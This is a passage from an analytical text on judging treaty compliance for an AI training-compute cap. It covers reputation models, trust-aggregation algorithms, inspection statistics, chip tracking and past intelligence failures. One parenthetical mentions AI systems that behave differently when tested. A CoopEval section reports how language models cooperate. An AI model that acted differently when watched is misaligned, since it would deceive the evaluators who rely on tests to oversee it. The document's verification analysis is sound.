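So far we have assumed that A sees every breach. If A's monitoring is unreliable, a reputation can wear away. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player can't keep a permanent reputation for conduct that wouldn't be in its interest if everyone knew its type.

Their proof needs two assumptions about monitoring. Every signal must be possible whatever the player does, so that neither an alarm nor its absence proves what the player did. And with enough signals, an observer must be able to work out how the player has been acting. In the main model each observer plays only once, but Cripps and colleagues say that most of the results also hold with a long-lived observer. The theorem doesn't apply where an opportunist would comply anyway, for example because the threat of retaliation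 satisfies the compliance condition.

After a long good record, A is almost sure that B is reliable, so a single alarm hardly changes A's mind. If B is an opportunist, it can therefore cheat a little with almost no damage to its reputation. This remains true after each small breach, so B keeps cheating, and the alarms slowly add up until A learns that B is an opportunist. With perfect monitoring, the first breach would expose B, so B has too much to lose by cheating and its reputation can last.

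A's confidence protects B. Suppose the monitors raise an alarm in 50% of years when B cheats and 10% of years when it complies, and A expects an opportunist to cheat this year. An alarm is then five times as likely if B is an opportunist as if it is not. It would raise A's credence that B is an opportunist from 20% to 56%, but if a long record of compliance had already lowered that credence to 1%, the same alarm would raise it only to 5%.

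The theorem puts no limit on how long A will take to learn the truth, and the wait can be very long. Suppose an opportunist cheats in one year out of ten. A's checks then raise an alarm in 14% of years, compared with 10% for a reliable state. Even if A knows both figures exactly, the odds that B is an opportunist grow by an average of less than 1% a year, and A would need roughly 570 years to go from a credence of 1% to 50%. If the opportunist cheated every year, A would need about nine years. A should therefore add up the small doubts in B's record and test them together, because each one is easy to explain away on its own. More frequent checks also help. If A ran independent monthly checks of the same quality, and the opportunist cheated in the same share of months, the wait would fall from about 570 years to 48.

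This result is consistent with that of Fudenberg and Levine, who measure what a patient player earns over the whole game. The player's early years of good standing can make up most of that total. Cripps and colleagues study what happens eventually, which they argue is the better guide when an analyst doesn't know how old a relationship is.

Yet some parties seem to keep their reputations for a very long time. One explanation is that types change. If there is always a small chance that an election or a coup has replaced B's government with one of a different type, A never becomes certain of B's type, and B has a reason to keep proving itself. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson that even a small chance of replacement is enough to restore the long-run value of a reputation.

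Another explanation is that observers forget. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky also describes, observers see only the last few periods, and their trust grows gradually with the time since the last abuse. Once the whole visible record is clean, an opportunist always exploits them, and the cycle starts again. If A gives less weight to old conduct because the counterparty may have changed, as the previous section suggested, it should make an exception for old betrayals that followed a long period without abuse.

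*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models how people react to one or two bad entries in a partner's otherwise clean record. Strangers meet at random and see a small sample of each other's past actions, and a few of them are committed types. Cooperation can survive if people cooperate after seeing no defections, sometimes defect after seeing one, and always defect after seeing two or more. But this works only if people gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. With T = 5 and the other payoffs as above, cheating gains 2 against a partner that complies but only 1 against one that cheats, so under their assumptions everyone except the committed types ends up defecting, even against partners with clean samples.

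### Reading a record before the stakes rise

B's good behaviour at low stakes may not change A's credence that B is an opportunist, but an opportunist can become much more likely to cheat when the stakes jump. If the cap doesn't bind for five years and then does, an opportunist's chance of cheating might go from 0% to 60%. If A has a 20% credence that B is an opportunist, it should raise its estimate of the chance that B will cheat from 0% to 12%, even though B has done nothing new.

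Statistical methods can hide this jump. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, models players who predict one another with a common machine-learning method. The method groups situations and penalises each extra group to keep the prediction simple. It tends to merge rare situations with frequent ones, because errors in rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. Suppose 95% of B's promises are small and B keeps 99% of them, while 5% are large and B keeps half. Merging the two groups adds only about 0.011 to the mean squared error. If the penalty for a second group is higher than that, the method merges them and predicts that B will keep 97% of its promises, large ones included. In Spiegler's model, players who form beliefs this way cooperate much less, partly because they overlook the rare punishments that make cooperation worthwhile. An analyst who applies B's overall compliance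 rate to a large promise makes the same mistake.

It is safer to go through the record one item at a time and ask how likely an opportunist would have been to do the same thing. A reliable type would have done all of it, so these probabilities are the likelihood ratios. For example:

| What B did | Chance that an opportunist would have done it | A's credence that B is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
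| (Before any evidence) | | 20% |
| Declared 20 data centres that satellites could see | 100% | 20% |
| Obeyed the cap for three years while it didn't bind | 100% | 20% |
| Obeyed it in a year when doing so cost B its lead | 60% | 13% |
| Declared a data centre that A couldn't have found | 30% | 4% |

The first two rows cover most of the record but don't change the credence. The whole change comes from the last two rows, which cover only two acts. The percentages are guesses, but A's analysts can argue about them one by one. For instance, someone might object to the last row because an opportunist could reveal one hidden site to draw attention away from another. If the chance that an opportunist would reveal a hidden site is 80% rather than 30%, the final credence is 11%.

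The most useful evidence comes from occasions when B had something to gain by cheating and believed nobody would notice, and A later found out what B had done. Such occasions are rare, and B may have suspected a test. (Researchers have the same difficulty with AI systems that behave differently when tested.) Good conduct just before a reward is much weaker evidence. If A promises a larger agreement after five clean years, every patient opportunist has a reason to behave for those five years, so A will learn little from them.

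A could keep its plans for a larger agreement to itself, so that some opportunists reveal themselves while a breach would still do little harm. But the prospect of the larger agreement also prevents breaches during those five years, and A would lose that protection. The choice depends on how bad an early breach would be compared with a later one. If A would lose 1 from a breach now and 50 from a breach of the larger agreement, it makes sense to risk an early breach for the information, provided that enough opportunists would breach early.

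## Using reports from others

Suppose A has dealt with B only twice, and B kept its promise both times. With a uniform prior, A's estimate that B will break the next promise is 1/4, or 25%. State C has a longer history with B and tells A that B has kept all 40 of its promises to C. If A gives these the same weight as its own two, the estimate falls to 1/44, or 2.3%. If A counts each as only a tenth of a promise, it falls to 1/8, or 12.5%. A's estimate therefore depends much more on how far it trusts C than on its own dealings with B.

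A should give C's report about B full weight only if the report is accurate and B treats A and C alike. But B may keep its promises to C because C sells it chips, and C may praise B to keep the sales going. A and C must also agree on what counts as a broken promise, such as whether a late declaration does.

### Discounting a report by its source

In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail designed for online trade, the two parties rate each other after each deal with two numbers, r for satisfaction and s for dissatisfaction. A central service adds up the ratings each party receives and uses the totals to publish a score of (r − s)/(r + s + 2), which is the mean of the beta distribution rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The service can give more weight to ratings from large deals, so that nobody can earn a high score from trivial ones.

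The service can also discount a rating according to who gave it, using a method from Jøsang's subjective logic. This divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good and s bad experiences, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). If A's opinion of C as a source is (b₁, d₁, u₁), and C's opinion of B is (b₂, d₂, u₂), then A's opinion of B on C's word is

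belief = b₁b₂, disbelief = b₁d₂, uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

A's distrust of C thus makes A uncertain about B, and doesn't make A distrust B.

Suppose A has found C right five times and never wrong. When A converts the combined opinion back into counts, the 40 kept promises that C reports count as 4.3, and A's estimate is 12%. C would gain little by exaggerating, because even a million kept promises would count as just under five. A source with no record has no effect.

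Jøsang and Ismail illustrated the system by plotting ratings for invented sequences of feedback. The plots show how the formulas behave, but not whether the ratings predict anyone's conduct. The system also gives less weight to reports from parties with worse reputations, which are based on how those parties treat their own partners. Such a reputation may not reflect how honestly a party reports on others, since a state can keep all its own promises and still lie about whether an ally kept its promises.

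### Judging reporters by their accuracy

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposes a trust model for software agents that judges reporters by what happened after their earlier reports. An agent first calculates how much of its beta distribution lies within a chosen margin of the mean, and asks others for reports only if that share is too low. After seeing B keep two promises, A can be only 34% confident that B's breach rate is within 10 percentage points of 25%. After 20 kept promises, A would be 96% confident that the rate was within 10 points of its new estimate.

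If A does ask C, it looks up what happened when C gave similar reports. TRAVOS sorts reports into bins, such as five bins of 20 points each. C's report of 40 kept promises implies that B keeps about 98% of its promises, which falls in the top bin (80% to 100%). Suppose A has had ten dealings with parties that C rated this highly, and they kept their promises every time. The beta distribution for those ten outcomes, starting from a uniform prior, has 91% of its area in the top bin (1 − 0.8^11), and TRAVOS takes this as the probability that C's report is accurate. If A had no experience of C's reports, the probability would be 20%, the width of the bin.

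TRAVOS then pulls C's report towards the uniform distribution, which represents knowing nothing. If C's accuracy is 91%, the mean and standard deviation of the adjusted report lie 91% of the way from those of the uniform distribution to those of C's original report. By the model's formulas, C's 40 kept promises become about 25 kept and 0.8 broken, and A's estimate falls from 25% to 6%. If C is a stranger, with an accuracy of 20%, they become about 1 kept and 0.3 broken, and A's estimate stays at about 25%.

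These bins are too wide for many agreements, because a reporter who rates a partner at 98% counts as accurate even if the true figure is 82%. A could narrow the top bin to 95–100%, but would then need 47 confirmed reports, instead of ten, to be 91% sure that C is accurate.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers, whose chances of keeping a contract ran from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Buyers could consult 20 reporters. Some were accurate, some made random errors, and some lied to mislead buyers as much as possible, for example by describing a 90% reliable seller as 10% reliable. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. Whenever any reporters lied, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the other system's, and it shrank as buyers gained experience with the reporters. Both systems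 did better than assuming 50% for every seller when half the reporters lied, but worse when all of them did.

Reports could also make a buyer's estimates worse than if it had used only its own experience. With half the reporters lying, this happened temporarily when buyers had only ten past dealings with each reporter, but not when they had 20. So A may do better to rely on its own short record of B until it has checked its sources. The simulated liars also lied consistently, which made them easier to learn about than a clever liar, who would report accurately for years and lie once, when it mattered.

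### Scores from a whole network

If A knows nothing about C, it can ask others about C, and then ask about them. In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea to an entire file-sharing network, where malicious users were passing off fake or damaged files as real ones. Each user takes the number of good files it has received from another user and subtracts the number of bad ones, counting a negative result as zero. It then divides these balances by their total, so that every user has one unit of trust to share out. A user's score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

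t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a × p_j

Here c_ij is the share of user i's trust that goes to user j. The algorithm reserves a fraction a of all trust for a few users known to be honest, such as the network's designers, and p_j is user j's share of that reserved trust. Each score depends on the others, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores are stable, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

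The reserved trust protects the scores from collusion. Suppose P gives all its trust to Q, and Q gives 90% to P and 10% to X. X and its accomplice Y give all their trust to each other. Without reserved trust, a little trust flows to X in every round and none comes back, so X and Y eventually hold all of it. If 20% is reserved for P, P ends up with 47%, Q with 38%, and X and Y with 15% between them.

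These scores are relative measures, not probabilities, so two users with equal scores might both be excellent or both be mediocre. Relative scores are enough for choosing whom to download from, but A can't replace B with someone more reliable, so A needs the probability that B will cheat. A could use the scores to decide which reporters to consult, then estimate the risk of a breach by other means.

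Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations where honest users sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. When 40% of users were malicious and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were bad without the scores and about 10% with them. In another test, malicious users mixed good files with bad ones. They did the most damage when half their files were good, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't deal with a user who sends one virus in every hundred files. A state that complies for years to carry out one large secret training run is a similar case.

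### Reports that share a source

Suppose C, D and E each tell A that B has kept 40 promises. With A's own two, that makes 122 kept promises and an estimate of 0.8%. But if all three got their figure from the same inspection agency, they are all describing the same 40 promises, and the estimate with the reports at full weight should still be 2.3%. Jøsang and Ismail therefore require that no report enter the total twice. A report may also repeat what A already knows. If C's good opinion of B comes from A's own public statements, C's report gives A no new evidence about B.

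The best remedy is to ask each reporter which promises it means, and then count each promise once. Where that is impossible, A can estimate how strongly the reporters' errors are correlated. If k equally precise reports have errors with a correlation of c, together they carry as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of reports can be worth more than two. A must guess the correlation, but assuming that it is zero is also a guess, and usually a worse one.

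### False praise, slander and new names

Someone who knows how others combine reports can try to manipulate the result. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just in time. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other.

Discounting praise from unknown sources makes this harder, but it means ignoring honest newcomers too. It also doesn't stop accomplices who behave well themselves. In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, some malicious users sent only good files and gave all the trust they could to partners who sent only bad ones. The group needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each malicious user mixed good files with bad. TRAVOS would do better against such accomplices because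 it scores their reports separately from their conduct, but only after A had dealt with many of the parties they praise.

Slander can distort A's estimate even more than praise can. If a rival of B's claims that B has broken ten promises, A's estimate that B will cheat rises from 25% to 79% at full weight, and to 40% at one-tenth weight. One defence is to ignore reports far from the average, as the beta system did in the TRAVOS tests. Teacy and colleagues object that this works only if a clear majority of reporters are honest. When nobody has dealt with B before, the only parties who offer an opinion may be those with a reason to lie. The filter can also remove the most valuable report, such as one from a state that has found a hidden data centre when nine others call B reliable.

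EigenTrust instead limits slander by counting a negative balance as zero, so a slanderer can only withhold trust. But an honest victim can also only withhold trust, so they end up rating a user who cheated them the same as a stranger.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many fake identities. Kamvar and colleagues let users choose someone with a score of zero for 10% of downloads, so that newcomers could prove themselves. An attacker with thousands of new names could take nearly all of those downloads, leaving honest newcomers almost no chance. Their remedy is to make each identity take effort to create, for example by requiring a user to read text from an image before joining. Honest newcomers have to make this effort too, and software can now read such images. State B could fund a dozen institutes that all vouch for it, though it can't invent countries.

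A party with a bad record may also start again under a new name. Suppose A gives the earlier 20% prior the weight of ten observations. A company that has kept two promises and broken six then has an estimated breach rate of 44%, which falls back to 20% if it returns under a new name. To remove the incentive to do this, A would have to treat every newcomer as a 44% risk. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero trust for this reason, which penalizes the honest ones. The alternative is to tie reputations to identities that are difficult to change. Jøsang and Ismail assume that someone has done this, while Kamvar and colleagues wanted users to remain anonymous. A laboratory could dissolve and reopen as a new company, so A should keep its records by staff and equipment as well as by name.

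### What a record should show

Even accurate reports don't always give strangers a reason to behave well. Heller and Mohlin, whose model the previous section described, found that small samples of a partner's past don't sustain cooperation if they show only how often the partner cheated and people gain most by cheating partners with clean records. This is because someone who always cheats then gets better treatment than someone honest.

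Reports that include more of what happened can help, as the table below shows. The last column uses the payoffs R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Heller and Mohlin exclude games where T is above 6, because taking turns at cheating would yield more than mutual compliance.

| What people see of a partner's past dealings | When cooperation can last | Values of T |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner cheated | T − R is less than P − S | below 4 |
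| Whether anyone cheated, but not who | T − R is less than half of R − S | below 4.5 |
| What both sides did | T − R is less than half of R − S | below 4.5 |
| What the partner did when the other side complied | Always | up to 6 |

In the second row, a dispute damages the reputations of both sides, including the innocent one. If the gain from cheating is large, future partners can deter it only by cheating people with a dispute on their record at least half the time. Each dispute then causes at least one more on average, because it goes on two people's records, and distrust spreads until nearly everyone cheats.

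The last row does best even though it leaves out information. It never records cheating against a cheat, so people can punish cheats without damaging their own reputations. Any register of breaches that the parties to the training cap publish should therefore leave out breaches against a partner that was itself in breach. But somebody would have to judge which side broke the agreement first, and the states may not accept the same judge. In all four cases, a population in which everyone cheats is also stable, so a good register makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

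### Reputation among AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to reputation. Six models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four games in which each player gains by being selfish, including the prisoner's dilemma. The paper reports average payoffs on a scale from 0%, the payoff when everybody defects, to 100%, the payoff when everybody cooperates.

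| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single game with no history | 7% |
| New partners, with each partner's recent history | 32% |
| The same, plus the history of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's actions | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the single game, given enough rounds and history where these matter. The models still did much worse with reputation than with repeated play, mediators or contracts. The gap between 32% and 23% is within the margins of error, so it is only weak evidence that the extra history did harm. But in further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds.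 The models may have had trouble using long records.

The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They didn't reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. The written reasoning that the researchers analysed mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions in the reputation condition.

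These results don't test Heller and Mohlin's conditions, because the payoffs in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0) fall on the boundary in the first three rows of their table. The results also come from six models, none newer than late 2025, with three runs of each combination. But every model was told that later partners would see what it did, and the models still missed most of the possible gain from cooperation. If B is an AI agent, A shouldn't lower its estimate much just because a breach would go on B's public record.

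## Reading inspection and intelligence evidence

State A can also gather its own evidence about B by buying satellite pictures, recruiting informants and, if the treaty allows, sending inspectors. Suppose A's monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of the years in which B exceeds the cap (the detection probability) and in 5% of the years in which B complies (the false-alarm rate).

### What alarms and silence are worth

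If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating this year, and an alarm goes off for 80% of cheaters and 5% of compliant states, an alarm raises A's estimate to 64%. Out of 1,000 states in B's position, 100 would cheat and 80 of those would set off an alarm. So would 45 of the 900 compliant states, which means 80 of the 125 alarms would be genuine. People often take an 80% detection probability to mean that a state that sets off an alarm has an 80% chance of having cheated, which is too high in this case.

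A year without an alarm is also evidence. Of the 875 states with no alarm, 20 would be cheating, so A's credence that the counterparty is cheating falls to 2.3%.

| Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Credence after an alarm | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 5% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |

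Reducing false alarms makes an alarm stronger evidence of cheating but hardly affects how strongly the absence of an alarm suggests compliance. When detection is already good, improving it further mainly makes the absence of an alarm stronger evidence of compliance.

A can check its figures by averaging the probabilities of cheating after an alarm and after silence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It expects an alarm with a probability of 12.5%, and 12.5% × 64% + 87.5% × 2.3% is about 10%, which is the prior. The average must always equal the prior, so an analyst who would become more suspicious after an alarm must become less suspicious after silence.

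An alarm usually leads to further investigation. Suppose A sends inspectors to the suspected site, and they would find a real breach 90% of the time and wrongly report one 2% of the time when there is none. If they find nothing, A's credence in a breach falls from 64% to 15%, still higher than the 10% it started with. If B had enough warning to clear the site, so that the inspectors would find a real breach only half the time, a clean inspection would lower A's credence only to 48%.

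All of this depends on error rates that A has to estimate. A can learn the false-alarm rate by using its detection system on allies it trusts. The detection probability is harder to estimate because A knows only about the breaches it detected. A could ask an ally to set up a secret site as a test, though the ally may not hide it as well as a determined cheat would.

### The route a cheat would choose

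*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways a state can break a rule on large-scale AI into four. The state can lie about what it did with its declared chips, or describe its work honestly and hope nobody notices that the work breaks the rule. It can also run extra work on declared chips without reporting it, or use chips it never declared.

The cheat needs only one of these routes to work and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. If A would detect 95%, 90%, 80% and 30% of breaches on the four routes, a well-informed cheat would take the fourth, and a year with no detected breach would leave a 7.6% chance of cheating. An analyst who used the 74% average would put that chance at 3%.

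Spending more on the first three routes would not raise A's confidence. Doubling the chance of detection on the fourth, to 60%, would lower A's credence in cheating to 4.5% after a year with no detection.

Baker and colleagues attach two caveats to the rule. A cheater may have practical reasons to avoid the least monitored route, such as its cost. It may also commit violations on several routes, each too small to notice but large in total. They suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each route at half the overall limit. The rule also assumes that B knows which routes A monitors least well. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would pick the fourth route and a 10% chance for each of the others, the overall chance of detecting a violation is 47.5%, and the probability that B is cheating if A finds no sign of it is 5.8%.

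The route B would use to cheat also affects how A should interpret alarms. If B would cheat only with undeclared chips, an alarm about its declared chips is false whether or not B is cheating, so it should not change A's credence that B is cheating. Four independent systems that each raise a false alarm in 5% of years will together raise at least one in 19% of years.

### Sensors that fail together

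A second monitoring system with the same error rates could settle most cases if its errors were independent of the first one's. If neither system raised an alarm, the estimated probability that A is cheating would fall from 10% to 0.5%. If both did, it would rise to 97%.

Now suppose that 15% of breaches are invisible to both systems because both look for the same sign and the cheater has removed it. Each system still detects 80% of breaches overall. But if neither system detects anything, A's credence in a breach falls only to 1.8%, compared with 2.3% when A had one system. Adding more systems that look for the same sign could not lower it much further.

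Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one recording the data that passes between chips and the other recording physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer caught half of all breaches and their failures were independent, only 1.6% of breaches would escape all six. But if the failures were linked, so that 20% of breaches could escape any layer, at least 20% would go undetected however many layers were added.

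The three layers that depend on people seem likely to fail together. If the staff involved are few and loyal, whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail, and spies would struggle to recruit them. States could set up these layers sooner than the three technical ones, which Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around until much more research is done. A treaty signed before then would therefore have less redundancy than "six layers" suggests.

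Detection failures that last from year to year cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all cheats would use a route that A can't see at all, where A gets only its usual false alarms, and half would use one where A detects 80% of breaches. After five years without an alarm, A's credence in cheating would be 5.3%, and after fifty it would be about the same. An analyst who used the average detection rate and treated each year as an independent test would reach 0.9% after five years.

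A sensor that stays quiet for too long may also be broken. A working sensor with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate has less than a 5% chance of staying quiet for 60 months, even if B complies throughout. If A initially saw a 5% chance that the sensor was dead or had been tampered with, it should raise that to 53% after 60 quiet months. A can avoid the problem by regularly testing each sensor on something that should set it off.

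### What can be counted in an AI agreement

Verification of the training cap would start with physical inputs: chips, the buildings that house them, and the electricity they use. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms are small enough to store almost anywhere. Researchers often measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would provide the same computing power.

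Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced through public information to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. A catalogue of the largest data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips, though its compilers didn't try to find smaller sites.

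Large sites are easy to spot because of their cooling equipment and power demand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, a site looks more and more like an ordinary commercial building.

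At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to carry out 10^26 operations. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in ten months | Can monitors find a site of that size? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 | Very unlikely from outside |
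| 10^25 | 1,000 | Difficult |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | Yes, though a hidden one can't be ruled out |

The cap of 10^26 in the running example is therefore near the limit of what satellites can detect. Lowering it to 10^25 might make the treaty safer if everyone obeyed, but A would learn much less from a year without evidence of a violation.

The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on one open study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. With a uniform prior, those four misses imply a detection probability of about 17% for the next small site, but four cases are too few to rule out a much higher figure. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers with public data, though they will do worse if a state hides its sites. Koopmanschap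 and Barten say that, with active concealment, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

A might instead estimate B's hidden stock by subtracting the chips it can see from the total B has acquired. Any error in the total produces an equal error in the estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's computing power that came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the authors trust the number only to within an order of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how much computing power Chinese users rent abroad. An error of 1% in 2.8 million would be 28,000 chips, enough to break the cap in under four months.

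Smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced AI chips into China despite US export restrictions. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is less than half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest. A treaty with inspectors in chip factories should do better than export controls that the importing country doesn't want to enforce, but these chips would already be missing when it took effect.

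Even finding a data centre and counting its chips perfectly wouldn't show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doesn't expect it to be enough to check only totals, such as the amount of computation that went into a model or the share of chips used for training.

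### How much a covert project could hold

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The forecasters who wrote it had to consider how much computing power China could keep out of the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports their estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and the chip companies' customer records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures describe the same plan, so A shouldn't treat them as independent estimates.

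The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

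The estimate covers only how much China could hide, so A needs a separate credence that China will try, based on incentives and past conduct. The estimate also depends on both sides executing competently, and a real government might trace far less than 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten leave 5% unaccounted for, which is well outside the range, though they worked from public records, without a treaty that required anyone to disclose their records.

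The word "unambiguous" also matters, because a covert project could avoid leaving unambiguous evidence and still leave traces. If A found three independent traces, each four times as likely with a covert project as without one, its credence that the project exists would rise from 10% to 88%, although no single trace would convince a sceptical ally.

Whether 0.1% is a small amount depends on what the agreement forbids. In the scenario, the danger is that a covert effort could grow into a decisive military advantage, and Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of the world's chips. A hidden stock of 200,000 H100s would therefore be tolerable under the plan, but it could carry out 10^26 operations in about two weeks, which would make the cap in the running example nearly worthless.

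Critics have challenged the assumption that monitors will have enough time to catch a breach. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would make any later race much faster, because it lets the world's stock of chips grow while holding back software. Detection that takes several days might then come too late. It also questions whether anyone can verify reliably against an opponent that attacks the verification system itself, perhaps with the help of millions of AI agents. The arithmetic supports the worry about late detection. If the chance of detection builds up at a steady rate and reaches 80% in a year, it is only 3% in the first week. A breach that needs a week to succeed would almost always succeed before it was detected, and A's silence up to that point would be almost no evidence of compliance.

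In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that limits on large data centres wouldn't help if somebody discovered a far more efficient learning algorithm, since dangerous AI could then run on modest hardware. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments had such an algorithm, each could defect without the other knowing. How much this should raise A's estimate depends on whether algorithms can improve that far without large experiments. A third commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is wrong, A can learn little about the danger from the number of missing chips.

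### Two intelligence failures

Analysts have made serious mistakes in both directions when judging whether a state was hiding weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Thirty years later, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles beyond some old munitions. The analysts didn't write down likelihood ratios, but we can roughly infer which ones they had in mind. The numbers below are only illustrations.

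The convention had no inspections, so years without reports of Soviet weapons were almost no evidence of compliance. If outsiders had a 5% chance of noticing a weapons programme, the lack of reports would lower a 10% estimate of the probability of cheating only to about 9.5%. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them, which made it easy to assume that the Soviet Union had no reason to cheat.

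In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter publicly in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, since anthrax does occur in livestock. Someone who knew only that there had been an outbreak might have judged it twice as likely if the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme as if it didn't. That would raise a 10% credence that the programme existed to 18%.

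Far more informative details emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Tainted meat would hardly ever produce that pattern. If it would do so one time in a hundred, and a leak nearly always, the credence rises from 18% to 96%. Until then, those who accepted the Soviet account had only a vague description of the evidence, so they overestimated how likely it was if the Soviet Union was innocent. Western governments learned the size of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989.

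Analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme that Western intelligence had mostly missed, and analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and carried out more than 700 inspections by March 2003 without finding any stockpiles.

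How much that should have changed an analyst's mind depends on the chance that Iraq could have kept real stockpiles hidden from the inspectors. If an analyst started out 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles and put this chance at 95%, his estimate would hardly move. If he put it at 30%, his estimate would fall to 73%, and at 10% it would fall to 47%. An analyst who explains every empty site as good concealment is using a figure near 100%, so empty sites can barely lower his estimate. Finding a stockpile would still be strong evidence that he was right, but his own assumption implies that inspectors would almost never find one.

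Iraq's evasiveness also misled analysts, who thought a country with nothing to hide would have cooperated to avoid invasion. But Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that he might still have weapons of mass destruction. If an armed Iraq had a 90% chance of being evasive and a disarmed one had a 10% chance, an analyst who initially thought Iraq was 50% likely to be armed should raise that estimate to 90% after seeing evasiveness. If a disarmed Iraq had a 60% chance of being evasive, the estimate should rise only to 60%.

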